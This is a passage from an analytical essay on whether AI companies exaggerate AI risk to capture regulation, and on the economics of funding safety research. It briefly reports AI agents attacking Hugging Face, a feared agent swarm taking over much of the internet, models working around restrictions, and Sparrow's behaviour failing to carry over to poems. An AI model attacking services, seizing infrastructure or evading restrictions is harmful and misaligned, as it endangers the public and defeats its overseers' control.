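Alexander's second point is his strongest. Dario Amodei and Sam Altman can't have made up the danger to promote companies they already owned, because both discussed it before their companies existed. Alexander links to a 62-page discussion from October 2013 in which Amodei debated strategy with Eliezer Yudkowsky and others who feared superintelligence. Amodei didn't work in technology at the time, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed. Altman wrote in early 2015, months before he co-founded OpenAI, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's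 continued existence.

We can't infer from their early sincerity what their companies would later lobby for. Alexander himself repeats a New Yorker story about Page Hedley, whom Amodei hired in 2017 to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics. Hedley proposed a coalition of AI laboratories to avoid an arms race. He recalled that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, kept asking how the company could raise more money and win. Arguments like this one shape a company's policy, and the people most afraid of AI don't always win them.

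Fear of AI can also be a reason to build it faster. In *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, criticises a strategy that Alexander wants to keep as an option. Under this strategy, the more careful companies would build dangerous AI as fast as they can, then use their lead to make it safe before reckless rivals catch up. Buterin says this is much the same as openly nationalist plans to dominate AI: "we are the good guys, and so we should accelerate".

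Alexander's third point, that the plots would be bad business, is right about the industry as a whole. AI is already unpopular, and few industries advertise that their product might kill their customers. The warnings also invite regulation. When AI leaders called for regulation in September 2026, President Trump asked why they would want rules that "will drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy", as Huamani (2026) reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*.

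But something that hurts an industry can help one company in it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei writes that many recruits joined Anthropic because it was known for some responsible practice. He says he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why, to push those companies to copy the practice, which he calls a "race to the top". A reputation for taking the danger seriously therefore also helps Anthropic hire people its rivals want.

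Alexander is therefore right to reject the idea that companies conspired to invent the danger, but his arguments apply less to regulatory capture. A company can lobby for a self-serving rule even when the danger is real, so the rules companies have asked for are better evidence about capture.

### Which laws have the companies supported?

If frontier companies were using fear to obtain strict rules that would put small rivals out of business, we would expect them to have lobbied for those rules. But in 2025 and early 2026, they mostly disagreed with one another about regulation.

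| Issue | Anthropic | OpenAI or its leaders |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53, California's 2025 law on frontier AI | Endorsed it before it passed | Asked the state to accept compliance with federal or European arrangements instead |
| Federal limits on state AI laws, 2025 | Amodei publicly opposed a ten-year ban on state regulation | Asked the White House for relief from state laws |
| Political spending, 2025–26 | Gave $20 million to a group that supports AI safeguards | Brockman helped to fund a group, with more than $100 million pledged, that opposes many state rules |

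California's SB 53 would be a poor way to shut out small companies, because its heaviest duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. It requires these large developers to publish their plans for handling catastrophic risks, and all frontier developers to report serious incidents. A rule that applied equally to all companies would favour the bigger ones. For example, if writing the plans and keeping them up to date cost $5 million a year, that would be 0.05% of revenue for a company with $10 billion in revenue, but 12.5% for a start-up with $40 million.

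The law could still favour Anthropic over other large companies, because Anthropic was already publishing a safety plan. This is the more plausible form of the accusation. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) says that Amodei has called only for regulation "of the sort that gives Anthropic a comparative advantage", and that he wants the government to require testing that his company already does.

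Karpf's complaint describes Anthropic's interest fairly, but it is hard to know what the company could do to satisfy it. Critics can call Anthropic a hypocrite if it asks for a rule it doesn't follow, or say it wants to burden its rivals if it adopts the practice first. A better test of the rule is whether it would reduce harm if another company had proposed it.

OpenAI's requests and Brockman's political spending both look like ordinary lobbying for lighter regulation, which is the opposite of what the strictest version of the capture theory predicts. Companies can even use the theory to argue for lighter regulation. *Reverse regulatory capture* describes industry interests that "cry 'regulatory capture' in order to oppose regulation". This tactic works better the more the public distrusts corporate power.

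### Amodei's call to slow down

Amodei has called for stronger measures over time. In January 2026 he said that transparency laws were the right place to start (SiliconANGLE, 2026). On 12 September he published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), which calls for AI companies to improve their models more slowly. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up the building of better AI and that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He feared that in six to twelve months a similar swarm of agents might be able to take over much of the internet.

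His plan has three steps. Companies would first give outside evaluators the same kind of access that employees have. Anthropic promised to do this whether or not others followed. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government support where the law requires it. Finally, democratic governments would seek agreement with authoritarian ones. Training would continue, but companies would take enough time to make their models safe and have evaluators confirm it.

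Karpf believes that Amodei means what he says, but objects that Amodei's concern "clearly takes a back seat to his commercial ambitions", since he isn't worried enough to delay selling shares in Anthropic to the public. Amodei writes that coordinated pacing would give developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

Whether pacing would favour Anthropic depends on what the rule limits. Suppose Anthropic's best model scores 100 on a capability test and a rival's scores 90. If no company may improve by more than ten points a year, the rival can never catch up while Anthropic uses its full allowance. If instead no model may score above 105 until evaluators are satisfied with its safety, the rival can catch up. Amodei's proposal to limit the *rate* of progress seems closer to the first rule, which protects the leader. But that rule would also hurt the leader if it had expected to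 widen its lead.

His November essay outlines legislation that could hurt Anthropic's business more. It has five parts: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement (AI that improves AI without people), and pacing of frontier AI development. A strict speed limit would be hard to explain as an attempt to raise the share price, because it would restrict work that, on Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic's share-offering documents present as essential to keeping up with its rivals. A loose limit might barely affect the company, because a ban on only "full" self-improvement would still let AI do most of the research.

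Some critics accuse Amodei of making AI sound too safe. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, is frustrated that Amodei feels obliged to open with AI's great potential and asserts, without much argument, that things will go well if everyone does their job. In the November essay, Amodei says that the right choices can make the risks "very small" and that stopping development is neither feasible nor desirable. A profit motive could easily produce that message, because it presents AI as dangerous enough to need a careful company but safe enough for that company to keep building it.

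The evaluators are the most important part of the plan, because without them nobody could check the other parts. Karpf asks who would pay them. He has seen Anthropic advertise junior jobs at around $400,000 a year, and expects that an evaluator with the same skills and a fifth of the pay would soon apply for one. Someone who hopes to work for a company next year may be reluctant to embarrass it now. Karpf compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before the energy company collapsed in 2001.

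Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Karpf replies that bank supervision works because governments require it and can impose large fines. Amodei also wants governments to make evaluators compulsory, so the two disagree less than it seems. They still need to settle who appoints the evaluators and whether anyone must act on what they find. Every frontier company could pay into a common fund, and a public body could choose the evaluators, so that no company could dismiss its own.

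### The September lawsuit

Altman, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly backed Amodei's proposals the day he published them. Six days later, four paying chatbot subscribers sued the four companies in a federal court in California. Huamani reports that they want to represent other subscribers nationwide. They allege that the leaders' statements amounted to an illegal agreement to compete less, which would make the subscriptions less valuable. They say the coordination began forming in July, when employees of several companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*.

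The subscribers object to companies agreeing among themselves to "substitute collective restraint for individual accountability". They don't object to one company deciding to slow down, or to companies asking the government for rules or an antitrust exemption. They also don't deny that AI is dangerous. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, said that AI "could kill us all" if profit-making companies control safety through private agreements.

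American antitrust law makes much the same distinction. Since the 1960s, the Supreme Court has generally protected companies that jointly ask the government for a law, even one that would hurt their competitors, but this protection doesn't cover agreements between rivals to restrict what they sell. The court hearing the lawsuit will have to decide whether four executives who endorsed an idea in public had agreed to do anything. The lawsuit is only an allegation, and it isn't evidence that the companies exaggerated the risk.

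It does point to a weakness in Alexander's claim that the plots would be bad for business. Training a new model is very expensive, and much of the reward comes from taking customers from rivals. If every company delays its next model, each can save money without falling behind. In the example of Alder and Birch, both companies earned more when both were careful than when both rushed. An agreement to delay could make the public safer and the companies richer, so we can't infer why the companies want it from the fact that they would profit.

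Amodei foresaw the legal problem and used his essay to ask the government for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", while Altman said that companies didn't need to wait for one. Senator Josh Hawley told a hearing that there was "no world" in which he would give such powerful companies an exemption, because they could use it to collude. A waiver could meet part of his concern by covering discussions of safety tests and security failures but not prices, customers or release dates. But pacing is partly about release dates, so the most useful agreements would also be the hardest to tell apart from a cartel.

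### Bootleggers and Baptists

In 1983 the economist Bruce Yandle described a pattern he called "bootleggers and Baptists". Some American states and towns banned shops from selling alcohol on Sundays. Baptists supported the ban because they thought drinking was wrong. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, liked it because it shut their legal competitors for a day. The Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason to pass the law, and the bootleggers could quietly profit from it.

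The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen applied the "bootleggers and Baptists" idea to AI in 2023. In his version, the Baptists are people who sincerely fear AI, and the bootleggers are executives who want protection from start-ups. He predicted that the bootleggers would get what they wanted. AI fits the pattern less neatly than alcohol. Amodei, for example, appears to be both, since his fear goes back to 2013 and his company could benefit from some of the rules he proposes.

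The other side has bootleggers too. Andreessen's firm invests in AI start-ups and helped fund the same political group as Brockman. Some people sincerely believe that AI regulation would slow medical progress or threaten free speech, and they can give respectability to companies that simply want fewer rules. Since both sides include bootleggers, finding one in a coalition is a poor way to decide which side is right. But it is a good reason to read the details of a bill, where a self-interested supporter is most likely to get something that the sincere ones didn't ask for.

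Safety advocates may have paid too little attention to this danger. In a discussion under *AI regulation is unsafe*, Richard Ngo, a researcher who has worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, wrote that supporters of regulation hadn't "thought very much" about how capture might make an AI catastrophe more likely. For example, a licensing system might leave two companies in control of the most powerful models, with close links to the officials who are supposed to regulate them. Another participant said that supporters usually admit regulation often misfires, but believe a world without it is even more likely to end badly. That may be a reason to have some rules, but it doesn't help anyone decide which ones to adopt.

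### Do safety organisations have an interest in alarm?

Safety organisations also benefit when people believe that AI could cause a catastrophe. Without that belief, many safety charities would close and their staff would have to find other work. Bengio found it painful to conclude that the danger was real, and a researcher who has spent ten years on alignment might find it as painful to stop believing in it.

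Many of these organisations also depend on a few donors. When the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022, safety groups lost a major funder, and some never received grants they had been promised. A group with few other funders may hesitate to publish something its main donor would dislike.

Several of those donors have had a stake in frontier companies. Jaan Tallinn, whose money the Survival and Flourishing Fund distributes, led Anthropic's first large investment round in 2021. Dustin Moskovitz, the main donor behind Coefficient Giving, invested too. FTX put about $500 million into Anthropic. Funders and companies also have personal ties. When Open Philanthropy recommended a $30 million grant to OpenAI in 2017, it disclosed that Holden Karnofsky, who would join OpenAI's board, lived in the same house as Dario Amodei and was engaged to his sister Daniela. She later co-founded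 Anthropic, where Karnofsky now works.

Financial ties between safety groups and AI companies may become stronger. Anthropic's co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. If some of this goes to safety groups, the groups' budgets will depend partly on Anthropic's share price. Mills reports that close links with the industry and a shared pool of funders have already created a "trust gap" for independent safety groups. A commenter from inside the field, responding to *Scott Alexander reacts to OpenAI's latest post*, urged effective altruists, whose charitable movement supplies much of AI safety's funding, to set aside their "all-too-close ties to the AI industry".

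These interests can bias people in different ways. Safety researchers want to keep their jobs, which gives them a reason to make the danger sound large. Donors who own shares in Anthropic have a reason to criticise it less harshly. Together, these interests could lead people to favour the view that AI is extremely dangerous but that a careful company should keep building it, which is roughly the strategy Buterin attacks. They would not lead people to favour Yudkowsky's demand that every company stop.

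Many researchers at safety organisations could earn far more at a frontier company, and Karpf assumes as much in worrying that evaluators will leave for better pay. Money alone is therefore a poor explanation for why they do this work, though they may still want status or be reluctant to admit a mistake.

Some donors have also tried to limit their conflicts of interest. Tallinn has said that he invested in AI companies partly to have a voice on safety. Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, have moved their Anthropic stake into a non-profit vehicle, so they no longer stand to gain personally, though their charitable budget could still grow with the company. METR, which Amodei names as a possible embedded evaluator, has had a policy of not taking payment from AI companies for its evaluations. That partly answers Karpf's question about salaries, but METR still relies on donors for money and on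 the companies for access to their models.

The best evidence that safety donors will listen to the other side is a 2023 contest in which Open Philanthropy offered $225,000 for essays that might change its thinking about AI risk. Several prizes went to writers who thought the danger smaller or more distant than the foundation did, including two who put the chance of transformative AI by 2043 below 1%. Few industries pay people to argue that their work is unnecessary, but the foundation has greatly increased its safety grants since then, so either the essays didn't persuade it or later events mattered more.

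Safety groups could earn more trust by publishing how much of their income comes from people with shares in AI companies. They could also state in advance what evidence would make them less worried, such as several years in which models became much more capable but no longer worked around restrictions. A group that then lowered its estimate of the risk, and accepted a smaller budget as a result, would show that its income doesn't determine its conclusions.

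## Does deep uncertainty argue for more safety research or less?

People draw opposite conclusions from how little anyone knows about advanced AI. Some think safety research is premature because nobody can study a danger before knowing what form it will take. Others think it is urgent because nobody can rule the danger out. Uncertainty is a good reason to fund research when people have a decent chance of learning something in time to make a better decision. It isn't a reason for research if they can't learn anything or wouldn't act on what they learned, though it may still be a reason for caution.

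*High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research*, a post on a forum for effective altruists, argues that nobody can be confident that superintelligence is more than a decade away, and that even a 1% chance of soon building something humanity might not survive calls for urgent investigation. In the discussion of *The basic argument for AI safety*, a critic objected, "Because the AGI technology does not exist, we cannot research it." LeCun makes the same objection in his remark about jet safety in 1925.

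### What exactly is unknown?

Under deep uncertainty, experts can't agree on the probabilities, or on which model of the situation is right. This differs from roulette, where players don't know where the ball will land but do know the odds. AI risk fits the definition of deep uncertainty well. In the 2023 forecasting project, the two sides' typical estimates still differed by more than a factor of 100 after weeks of argument.

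How much research can help depends on what people are uncertain about. Nobody fully understands how today's language models work, or why a model sometimes gets around a restriction instead of stopping. Researchers can reduce this ignorance now, because they can run experiments on the models.

Ignorance about future systems is harder to reduce, and people can be very unsure about one aspect of them but confident about another. In *The Problem* (2024), MIRI, the institute Yudkowsky co-founded, says it would be uncomfortable ruling out AI more capable than any human within a year or two, and moderately surprised if such AI were still two decades away. Despite this wide range of dates, its researchers say that if such AI arrives this decade, the result will be an unprecedented catastrophe. Better forecasts of the date would probably not change their advice.

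People also disagree about whether safety research works. In August 2026 Yudkowsky debated Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute. *Transcript* (gustaf, 2026) records Yudkowsky saying that aligning superintelligence was "kind of beyond the reach of current human institutions", and Irving signalling strong disagreement. The only good way to find out who is right is to fund some of the research and see how far it gets.

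Before the first atomic bomb test in 1945, some physicists wondered whether the explosion could set the atmosphere on fire, and calculated that it almost certainly couldn't. *Superintelligence* (Idle Words, 2016), a sceptical talk about AI risk, argues that they could trust this answer because they understood the laws of nuclear reactions fairly well. Nobody knows any comparable laws for the behaviour of a superhuman AI, so a few months of calculation won't settle whether one would be dangerous. Even the physicists had some doubts, and three of them called further work "highly desirable" when they wrote up the analysis in 1946.

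### What is it worth to know?

In economics, the value of information is how much better people can expect a decision to turn out if they learn something before making it. Suppose a company must decide whether to release an AI system. Releasing it will gain society $20 billion if the system is safe and cost society $100 billion if it is dangerous. Holding it back gains and costs nothing.

If the chance of danger is 10%, releasing the system is worth $8 billion on average (90% of $20 billion, minus 10% of $100 billion), so the company should go ahead. Finding out for certain beforehand whether the system was dangerous would be worth $10 billion, because the company would then release it only if it was safe, and the average would rise to $18 billion.

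At a 1% chance of danger, knowing whether the system is dangerous is worth only $1 billion, because the company would nearly always learn that its plan to release the system was right. At 90%, the company would hold the system back and would rarely learn that this was a mistake. Knowing is worth most when the chance of danger is one in six, because releasing the system is then worth nothing on average, the same as holding it back.

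Research can also lead to a fix. The last column of the table shows the case where researchers can find and remove the danger, so the company can always release the system safely. The amounts are in billions of dollars.

| Chance of danger | Best choice without research | Value of knowing | Value of knowing and repairing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Release | 1 | 1.2 |
| 10% | Release | 10 | 12 |
| One in six | Either | 16.7 | 20 |
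| 50% | Hold back | 10 | 20 |
| 90% | Hold back | 2 | 20 |

Someone who is nearly sure that a system is dangerous should pay little for another test but a lot for a way to make it safe. This may be why very worried people are often unimpressed by research that only measures the risk.

Real studies also miss some dangerous systems. If a study catches 60% of them and never raises a false alarm, it is worth $6 billion at a 10% chance of danger. When the study finds nothing, the chance of danger falls to about 4%, and the company can release the system with more confidence. At a 50% chance of danger, the same study is worth nothing. Even if it found no problem, the chance of danger would still be about 29%, well above the one-in-six threshold, so the company would hold the system back whatever the study found. Two people who agree about a study's accuracy can therefore disagree about whether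 to fund it because they start with different estimates of the danger.

### Why disagreement matters

Now suppose half the experts put the chance of danger at 1% and half put it at 50%, and the company thinks each group is equally likely to be right. The average is 25.5%, so the company should hold the system back. But a study might be able to show which group is right. If it showed the chance was 1%, the company would release the system and expect to gain $18.8 billion. If it showed the chance was 50%, the company would hold the system back and gain nothing. The study is therefore worth the average of the two, $9.4 billion.

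If instead all the experts agreed on 25.5% and nobody could learn anything more, the average probability would be the same and the company would make the same choice, but research would be worth nothing. Disagreement makes research more promising because at least one group must be wrong, and it may be possible to find out which.

Resolving the uncertainty may be impossible, or take too long. In the forecasting project, even one of the most promising future events seemed likely to bring the two sides only slightly closer.

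Some disagreements aren't worth settling because the answer wouldn't affect the decision. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, describes a conversation between Daniel Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil about whether AI will become more competent than any human expert in an intelligence explosion before 2029. Erdil puts the chance at around 20% and Kokotajlo at more than 50%. They agreed that society needs a serious plan either way. Finding out who is right would matter much more to someone deciding whether to start a five-year research programme.

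A critic could object that under deep uncertainty the company has no basis for treating the two groups of experts as equally likely to be right. But the company can choose without probabilities, for example by minimising its worst possible regret, which is the gap between the outcome of its choice and the outcome the best choice would have produced. Its regret is $100 billion if it releases a dangerous system and $20 billion if it holds back a safe one. If it pays $3 billion for a study that shows whether the system is safe, its regret is at most $3 billion, so under this rule it should buy the study.

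This rule penalizes imperfect research. If the company relies on a study that misses 40% of dangerous systems, its expected regret when the system is dangerous is $43 billion (40% of $100 billion, plus the cost of the study). Under this rule, the company would do better to skip the study and hold the system back.

Gan applied the rule to a company that must decide what share of its compute to spend on safety before it knows how well safety research works. Among the options he tested, committing early did almost as well as knowing in advance, unless the safety work also made models more capable. The result comes from a model built on assumed risks, but it suggests that a funder can start without knowing how productive the research will be.

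### Keeping options open

Engineers who flood a valley to make a reservoir can't get the valley back, but if they wait a year, they can still flood it, and by then people may know more about what the valley is worth. In 1974 Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and independently Claude Henry, showed that being able to change one's mind has value in itself, now usually called option value. A decision-maker who ignores it will be too quick to do things that can't be undone.

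Greater uncertainty can make the option to wait more valuable. For example, if one investment is equally likely to gain or lose $20 million and another is equally likely to gain or lose $60 million, committing to either now is worth nothing on average. If an investor can wait to learn the outcome and invest only in a winner, waiting is worth an average of $10 million for the first investment and $30 million for the second.

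*Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) uses this reasoning in a model of firms deciding whether to adopt AI. More uncertainty raises the value of delaying a commitment the firm can't reverse. It can also raise the value of a small pilot project, because the firm risks little and might learn that the technology is worth having.

Safety research, like a pilot project, can be stopped if it doesn't work. If a government funds it for three years and learns nothing, it has lost the money and some talented people's time. But if a company releases a system it can't control, it may not be able to reverse the decision. On this argument, deep uncertainty should make people more cautious about building dangerous systems and more willing to pay for studies of them.

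The main objection is that precautions can be irreversible too. Charles Kolstad pointed this out about climate policy in the 1990s. Money invested in cutting emissions is hard to recover, so the prospect of learning more can also be a reason to spend less now.

Katja Grace, who leads the AI Impacts surveys, and the pseudonymous writer wolajacy disagree about whether this applies to a pause in AI development. Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, sees little risk that society would stop AI and then fail to restart it for an extremely long time, because people are unlikely to forget about something so useful. wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, expects a pause to scare off the investors whose money drives progress, and considers never building superintelligence worse than a moderate existential risk.

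Grace's view is easier to believe for a short pause than for one that lasts decades, during which companies and skilled teams might break up. But the objection hardly applies to research grants, which don't prevent anyone from building AI later. Someone who fears that a pause would be permanent can still support the research.

### Weitzman and the worst outcomes

In a 2009 paper on climate change, the economist Martin Weitzman argued that when people have little data, the most extreme outcomes can matter more than all the likely ones. An outcome nobody has seen might be impossible or only rare, so a careful forecaster can't assume its probability is negligible.

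Extreme outcomes dominate the expected damage if their probability falls more slowly than their severity grows. Suppose there is a 10% chance of losing $1 billion, and each time the loss grows tenfold, its probability falls twentyfold. The first loss adds $100 million to the expected damage, the next adds $50 million and the one after that $25 million, so the total never exceeds $200 million. But if the probability falls only fivefold each time, the additions are $100 million, $200 million, $400 million and so on, and the total grows without limit. Weitzman showed that poor data can lead to the second pattern. Under certain assumptions, society should then be willing to give up almost everything to avoid a catastrophe.

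William Nordhaus, Weitzman's best-known critic, replied that this conclusion holds only if the harm people suffer grows without limit as they approach losing everything. The same assumptions would justify almost unlimited spending on any other remote danger, such as an asteroid. If there is some limit to how bad an outcome can be, the total expected harm is finite.

The possibility of extremely good outcomes also complicates the argument. Growiec and Prettner asked how much risk of extinction a well-meaning planner would accept in return for the wealth that AI could bring. If people's wellbeing could rise without limit, the gains could outweigh the danger. If wellbeing has a limit, the planner might refuse to build the AI unless the risk could be cut to zero. In both cases the planner would pay a lot to reduce the risk. How much extreme wealth would improve people's wellbeing therefore affects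 the decision to build the AI much more than the decision to make it safer.

Weitzman's argument is still useful without its most extreme conclusion. Someone who has no data on superhuman AI can't infer that it is safe. But his argument is about how bad the danger might be, and even a severe danger can justify a research programme only if the programme has some chance of reducing it.

### Does ignorance justify a figure of 50%?

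In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, a TIME essay published on 3 October 2026, Irving (2026) writes that there is "about a 50% chance we all die" because of AI systems smarter than people, and that what people do in the next two to ten years will decide the outcome. He is "not claiming precision" and uses the number to highlight that several of the most basic debates about AI remain unresolved. He doesn't expect anyone to resolve them until it is too late to change course, so he wants people to pause AI development now, despite the uncertainty.

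The warning about precision is easy to lose. The headline of *OpenAI safety leader quits amid further expert warning* (Milmo, 2026), published the next day, repeats the "50% chance we all die" without it.

Unresolved debates can't by themselves justify a 50% chance of extinction. Someone with nothing better to go on might divide the probability equally between extinction and survival. But they could equally divide it among three outcomes (extinction, survival under the rule of machines, and survival with people in charge), which would give extinction a third.

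Counting the debates doesn't help estimate the risk either. Suppose there are three independent debates, each with an even chance of turning out badly. The chance that people die is 12.5% if all three must turn out badly, and 87.5% if any one is enough.

Irving gave more specific reasons for worry in a podcast interview with Tom Reed in June 2026. He said the leading companies all plan to train models to have a good character, have models help supervise one another, and watch them closely. He thinks this combination could work, but that nobody has a strong argument that it will. All the evidence comes from models that are still worse than people in important ways, and he expects an abrupt change once models surpass their supervisors.

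Irving gave an example from DeepMind, where his team trained a model called Sparrow to answer factual questions without being racist. When they also trained it to write poetry, it still answered the questions politely but would write horribly racist poems. Irving and Dario Amodei had already argued about this problem at OpenAI around 2018. Amodei expected a model trained on plenty of good behaviour to keep behaving well as it grew, and Irving was less sure.

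The Sparrow story shows that good behaviour can fail to carry over to a new kind of task. But it is one anecdote about a model from about 2022, and Irving accepts that better models may generalise better. His reasons support taking the danger very seriously, but they don't show that the chance is 50% rather than 20% or 80%.

Irving's recommendation may not depend much on his exact estimate. In the example of the company, the right choice is the same at 25% as at 50%, because both are above one in six. So a reader who thinks the risk is half what Irving estimates could still agree with him about a pause. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% probably couldn't, and the essay's appeal to uncertainty gives them little reason to accept a number as high as his.

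There is some tension between the essay and the case for research. If nobody can resolve the main debates in time, then a study that tries to resolve them is worth nothing as information. Yet Irving is a founder and the chief scientist of Resolution, a non-profit that does alignment research and is hiring. (He therefore has an interest in people believing that this work is needed.)

The two positions are compatible if a pause gives researchers more time, or if they can learn something useful without answering every question. Irving told Reed that a negative result would be valuable. If Resolution can show mathematically that a family of training methods fails under certain conditions, companies will know which methods to abandon, even if nobody yet knows what will work.

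Uncertainty about which method will work is also a reason to try several. Paul Christiano thinks no current approach has a better than even chance of letting people control superintelligence (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). If three approaches each had a 40% chance and failed for unrelated reasons, the chance that at least one would work would be 78%. If they all shared the same flaw, it would still be 40%. Funders should therefore prefer approaches that depend on different assumptions. They also need research into how to tell which approach has worked, because otherwise having several is little help.

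### Can a tiny chance of a huge loss justify anything?

In the thought experiment philosophers call Pascal's mugging, a stranger asks a passer-by for $10 and says he will use magic to kill a trillion trillion people if she refuses. He is almost certainly lying. But if she gives his story a one-in-a-billion-billion chance of being true, refusing would lead to a million deaths on average. Most people would refuse, and they would be right to distrust any argument for paying.

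Critics say the case for AI safety works in the same way. In the discussion of *The basic argument for AI safety*, one commenter noted that 1.2 billion people believe in Hinduism, and asked whether readers should give it more than a 1% chance of being correct, since its stakes are also very large. Another replied that AGI doesn't conflict with the known laws of physics, and that some of the world's largest companies are trying to build it. He also gave a deliberately cautious estimate, in which a 25% chance of AGI within a century averages 2.5% per decade, and dividing that by five for the next decade still leaves 0.5%.

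That is a chance of AGI, not of a catastrophe, but the reply is basically sound. The mugger's argument depends on multiplying a tiny probability by as many victims as he likes to claim, and the argument for safety research requires neither. The sceptics in the forecasting project put the risk of an existential catastrophe at about one in a thousand. A one-in-a-thousand chance of extinction amounts to eight million expected deaths, counting only the eight billion people alive today. A research programme that cut that risk by a hundredth would save 80,000 lives on average.

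Someone who puts the risk at one in a billion would expect the same programme to save less than a tenth of a life, and can reasonably refuse to fund it. But they would need very good evidence to be so confident about a technology that doesn't exist yet.

The objection is stronger against particular projects. The reduction of a hundredth is an assumption, and a researcher with a weak proposal may be tempted to defend it by stressing how terrible extinction would be. If the project has almost no chance of teaching anyone anything, and looks worthwhile only because of trillions of future lives, the funder is in the passer-by's position.

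### Would it be cheaper to wait?

Some critics accept all this but think researchers should wait until they know the design of the dangerous systems. People disagree about how well lessons from today's models will carry over, but this uncertainty only reduces the value of research and doesn't remove it. The imperfect study in the example was worth $6 billion. If there is only a 30% chance that its methods will work on the dangerous systems, it is worth $1.8 billion. The critics are right only if the chance is so low that the study costs more than it is worth.

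A better reason to wait is that research may become easier. Stronger AI models can help with experiments and proofs, and researchers will be able to study systems closer to the ones they fear. The strategy Buterin criticised depends on this. Alexander (2026) explains in *Against SURA* that the careful companies would stop just short of superintelligence and spend their lead of perhaps two or six months on alignment, with help from very advanced AI. He calls the plan dangerous but finds it hard to think of a better one if governments can't agree on a pause.

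*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) uses an economic model to compare pausing AI development earlier or later in a period of very fast progress. In its main scenario, a one-month pause at the start would raise the chance of avoiding catastrophe by about an eighth, for example from 25% to 28%. If the company developing the AI moved its research compute into safety during the pause, the chance would rise to about 32%. A pause is less useful the later it starts, and after about 16 months it makes things worse, because by then the company is running a dangerous model every day and little danger lies ahead for new knowledge to prevent.

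An early pause can lose its advantage if stronger AI models make safety research productive enough, and Alexander's plan relies on this happening. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) uses a similar model and shows that the value of a delay depends heavily on what safety research discovers in that time. If it discovers nothing, the delay only prolongs people's exposure to existing systems.

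These results depend on assumptions about how danger and knowledge grow, and nobody has measured either. They still give some reason to question the idea that waiting does no harm. A funder who expects research to be much easier in two years could also prepare now, by training researchers and building tests of whether an AI's help with alignment is any good. If companies follow a plan like Alexander's, they will have only a few months, which is too little time to start a field from nothing.

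### Will anyone act on the findings?

If the company in the example has decided to release its system whatever the study finds, the study is worth nothing, no matter how uncertain everyone is or how well the researchers do their work.

Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, distinguishes three abilities that a safe outcome depends on: building more capable AI safely, judging how dangerous a particular step would be, and holding back when it is too dangerous. (Carlsmith works at Anthropic but writes that he speaks only for himself.) Research mainly improves the first two, and a better warning doesn't help if competition makes it impossible for anyone to stop.

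Companies do sometimes act on bad news, as OpenAI did when it paused training and shelved a launch. But the findings in those cases were unusually clear, and much research produces results that people can read in more than one way. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, Irving (2026) doubts that companies would keep a promise to pause if others did, because they would have to act on ambiguous evidence about their rivals' plans, which he says companies tend not to do. They could easily fail to act on a worrying but uncertain result about a model for the same reason.

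Researchers and campaigners can be just as hard to persuade. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) is a response by three founders of the AI company Mechanize to critics who say its work will destroy the world. They accuse the critics of telling stories that no evidence could disprove. They have a business to defend, but the accusation is a fair challenge to anyone who asks for research money. Experiments are no use as a source of information to someone who would expect catastrophe, or dismiss the danger, whatever the results.

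Funders can deal with part of this problem by asking applicants which decision a study might affect, who will make that decision and what result would change it. If a company has promised to delay a launch when a model fails a certain test, making that test more accurate is clearly valuable. Applicants proposing basic research often can't answer these questions, because nobody can predict which decisions a better understanding of neural networks will affect. Funders shouldn't reject all basic research for that reason, but they should expect most of these projects to change nothing and back enough of them that a few successes can justify the spending on all of them.

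## How much spending could the risk justify?

If AI has a 1% chance of killing everyone in the next two decades, ordinary cost-benefit analysis could justify spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year to prevent it. That holds only if the spending removes a good part of the risk, and nobody has measured how much risk a given sum removes. Economists have had to assume a figure, and their results depend heavily on it. The case for a smaller budget, perhaps $10 billion a year, is much stronger, because the work would be worth its cost even if it removed only a hundredth of that 1% risk.

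### The price of a 1% risk

American government agencies value a life at about $10 million when they decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost. The figure reflects how people trade money against small risks. If workers want an extra $1,000 to accept an additional 1-in-10,000 chance of death, 10,000 such workers together receive $10 million for a risk that kills one of them on average.

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025) applied this value to AI. He multiplied $10 million by a 1% risk of death to get $100,000, the most an average American should be willing to pay to remove the risk. That is more than a year of American GDP per person, which is about $85,000. If the danger could arrive at any time in the next two decades, people can spread the payment over 20 years, at $5,000 a year each. This is just under 6% of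 GDP, though Jones puts it at 5%.

Jones's calculation counts only people who are alive today, so voters can accept his reasoning even if they don't care about the far future. Shulman and Thornley likewise argue that standard cost-benefit analysis justifies much more government spending on catastrophic risks, without counting the trillions of people who might live in the future.

Jones compares AI with Covid-19. The United States lost nearly 4% of GDP when people cut back their economic activity to avoid a disease with a mortality rate of around 0.3%. If avoiding a 0.3% risk was worth that much, avoiding a 1% risk should be worth at least as much. Jones gives the comparison limited weight, and he says there is little sense that 4% was the right amount. The 0.3% also reflects deaths that happened despite the precautions, so it doesn't measure how many lives the precautions saved.

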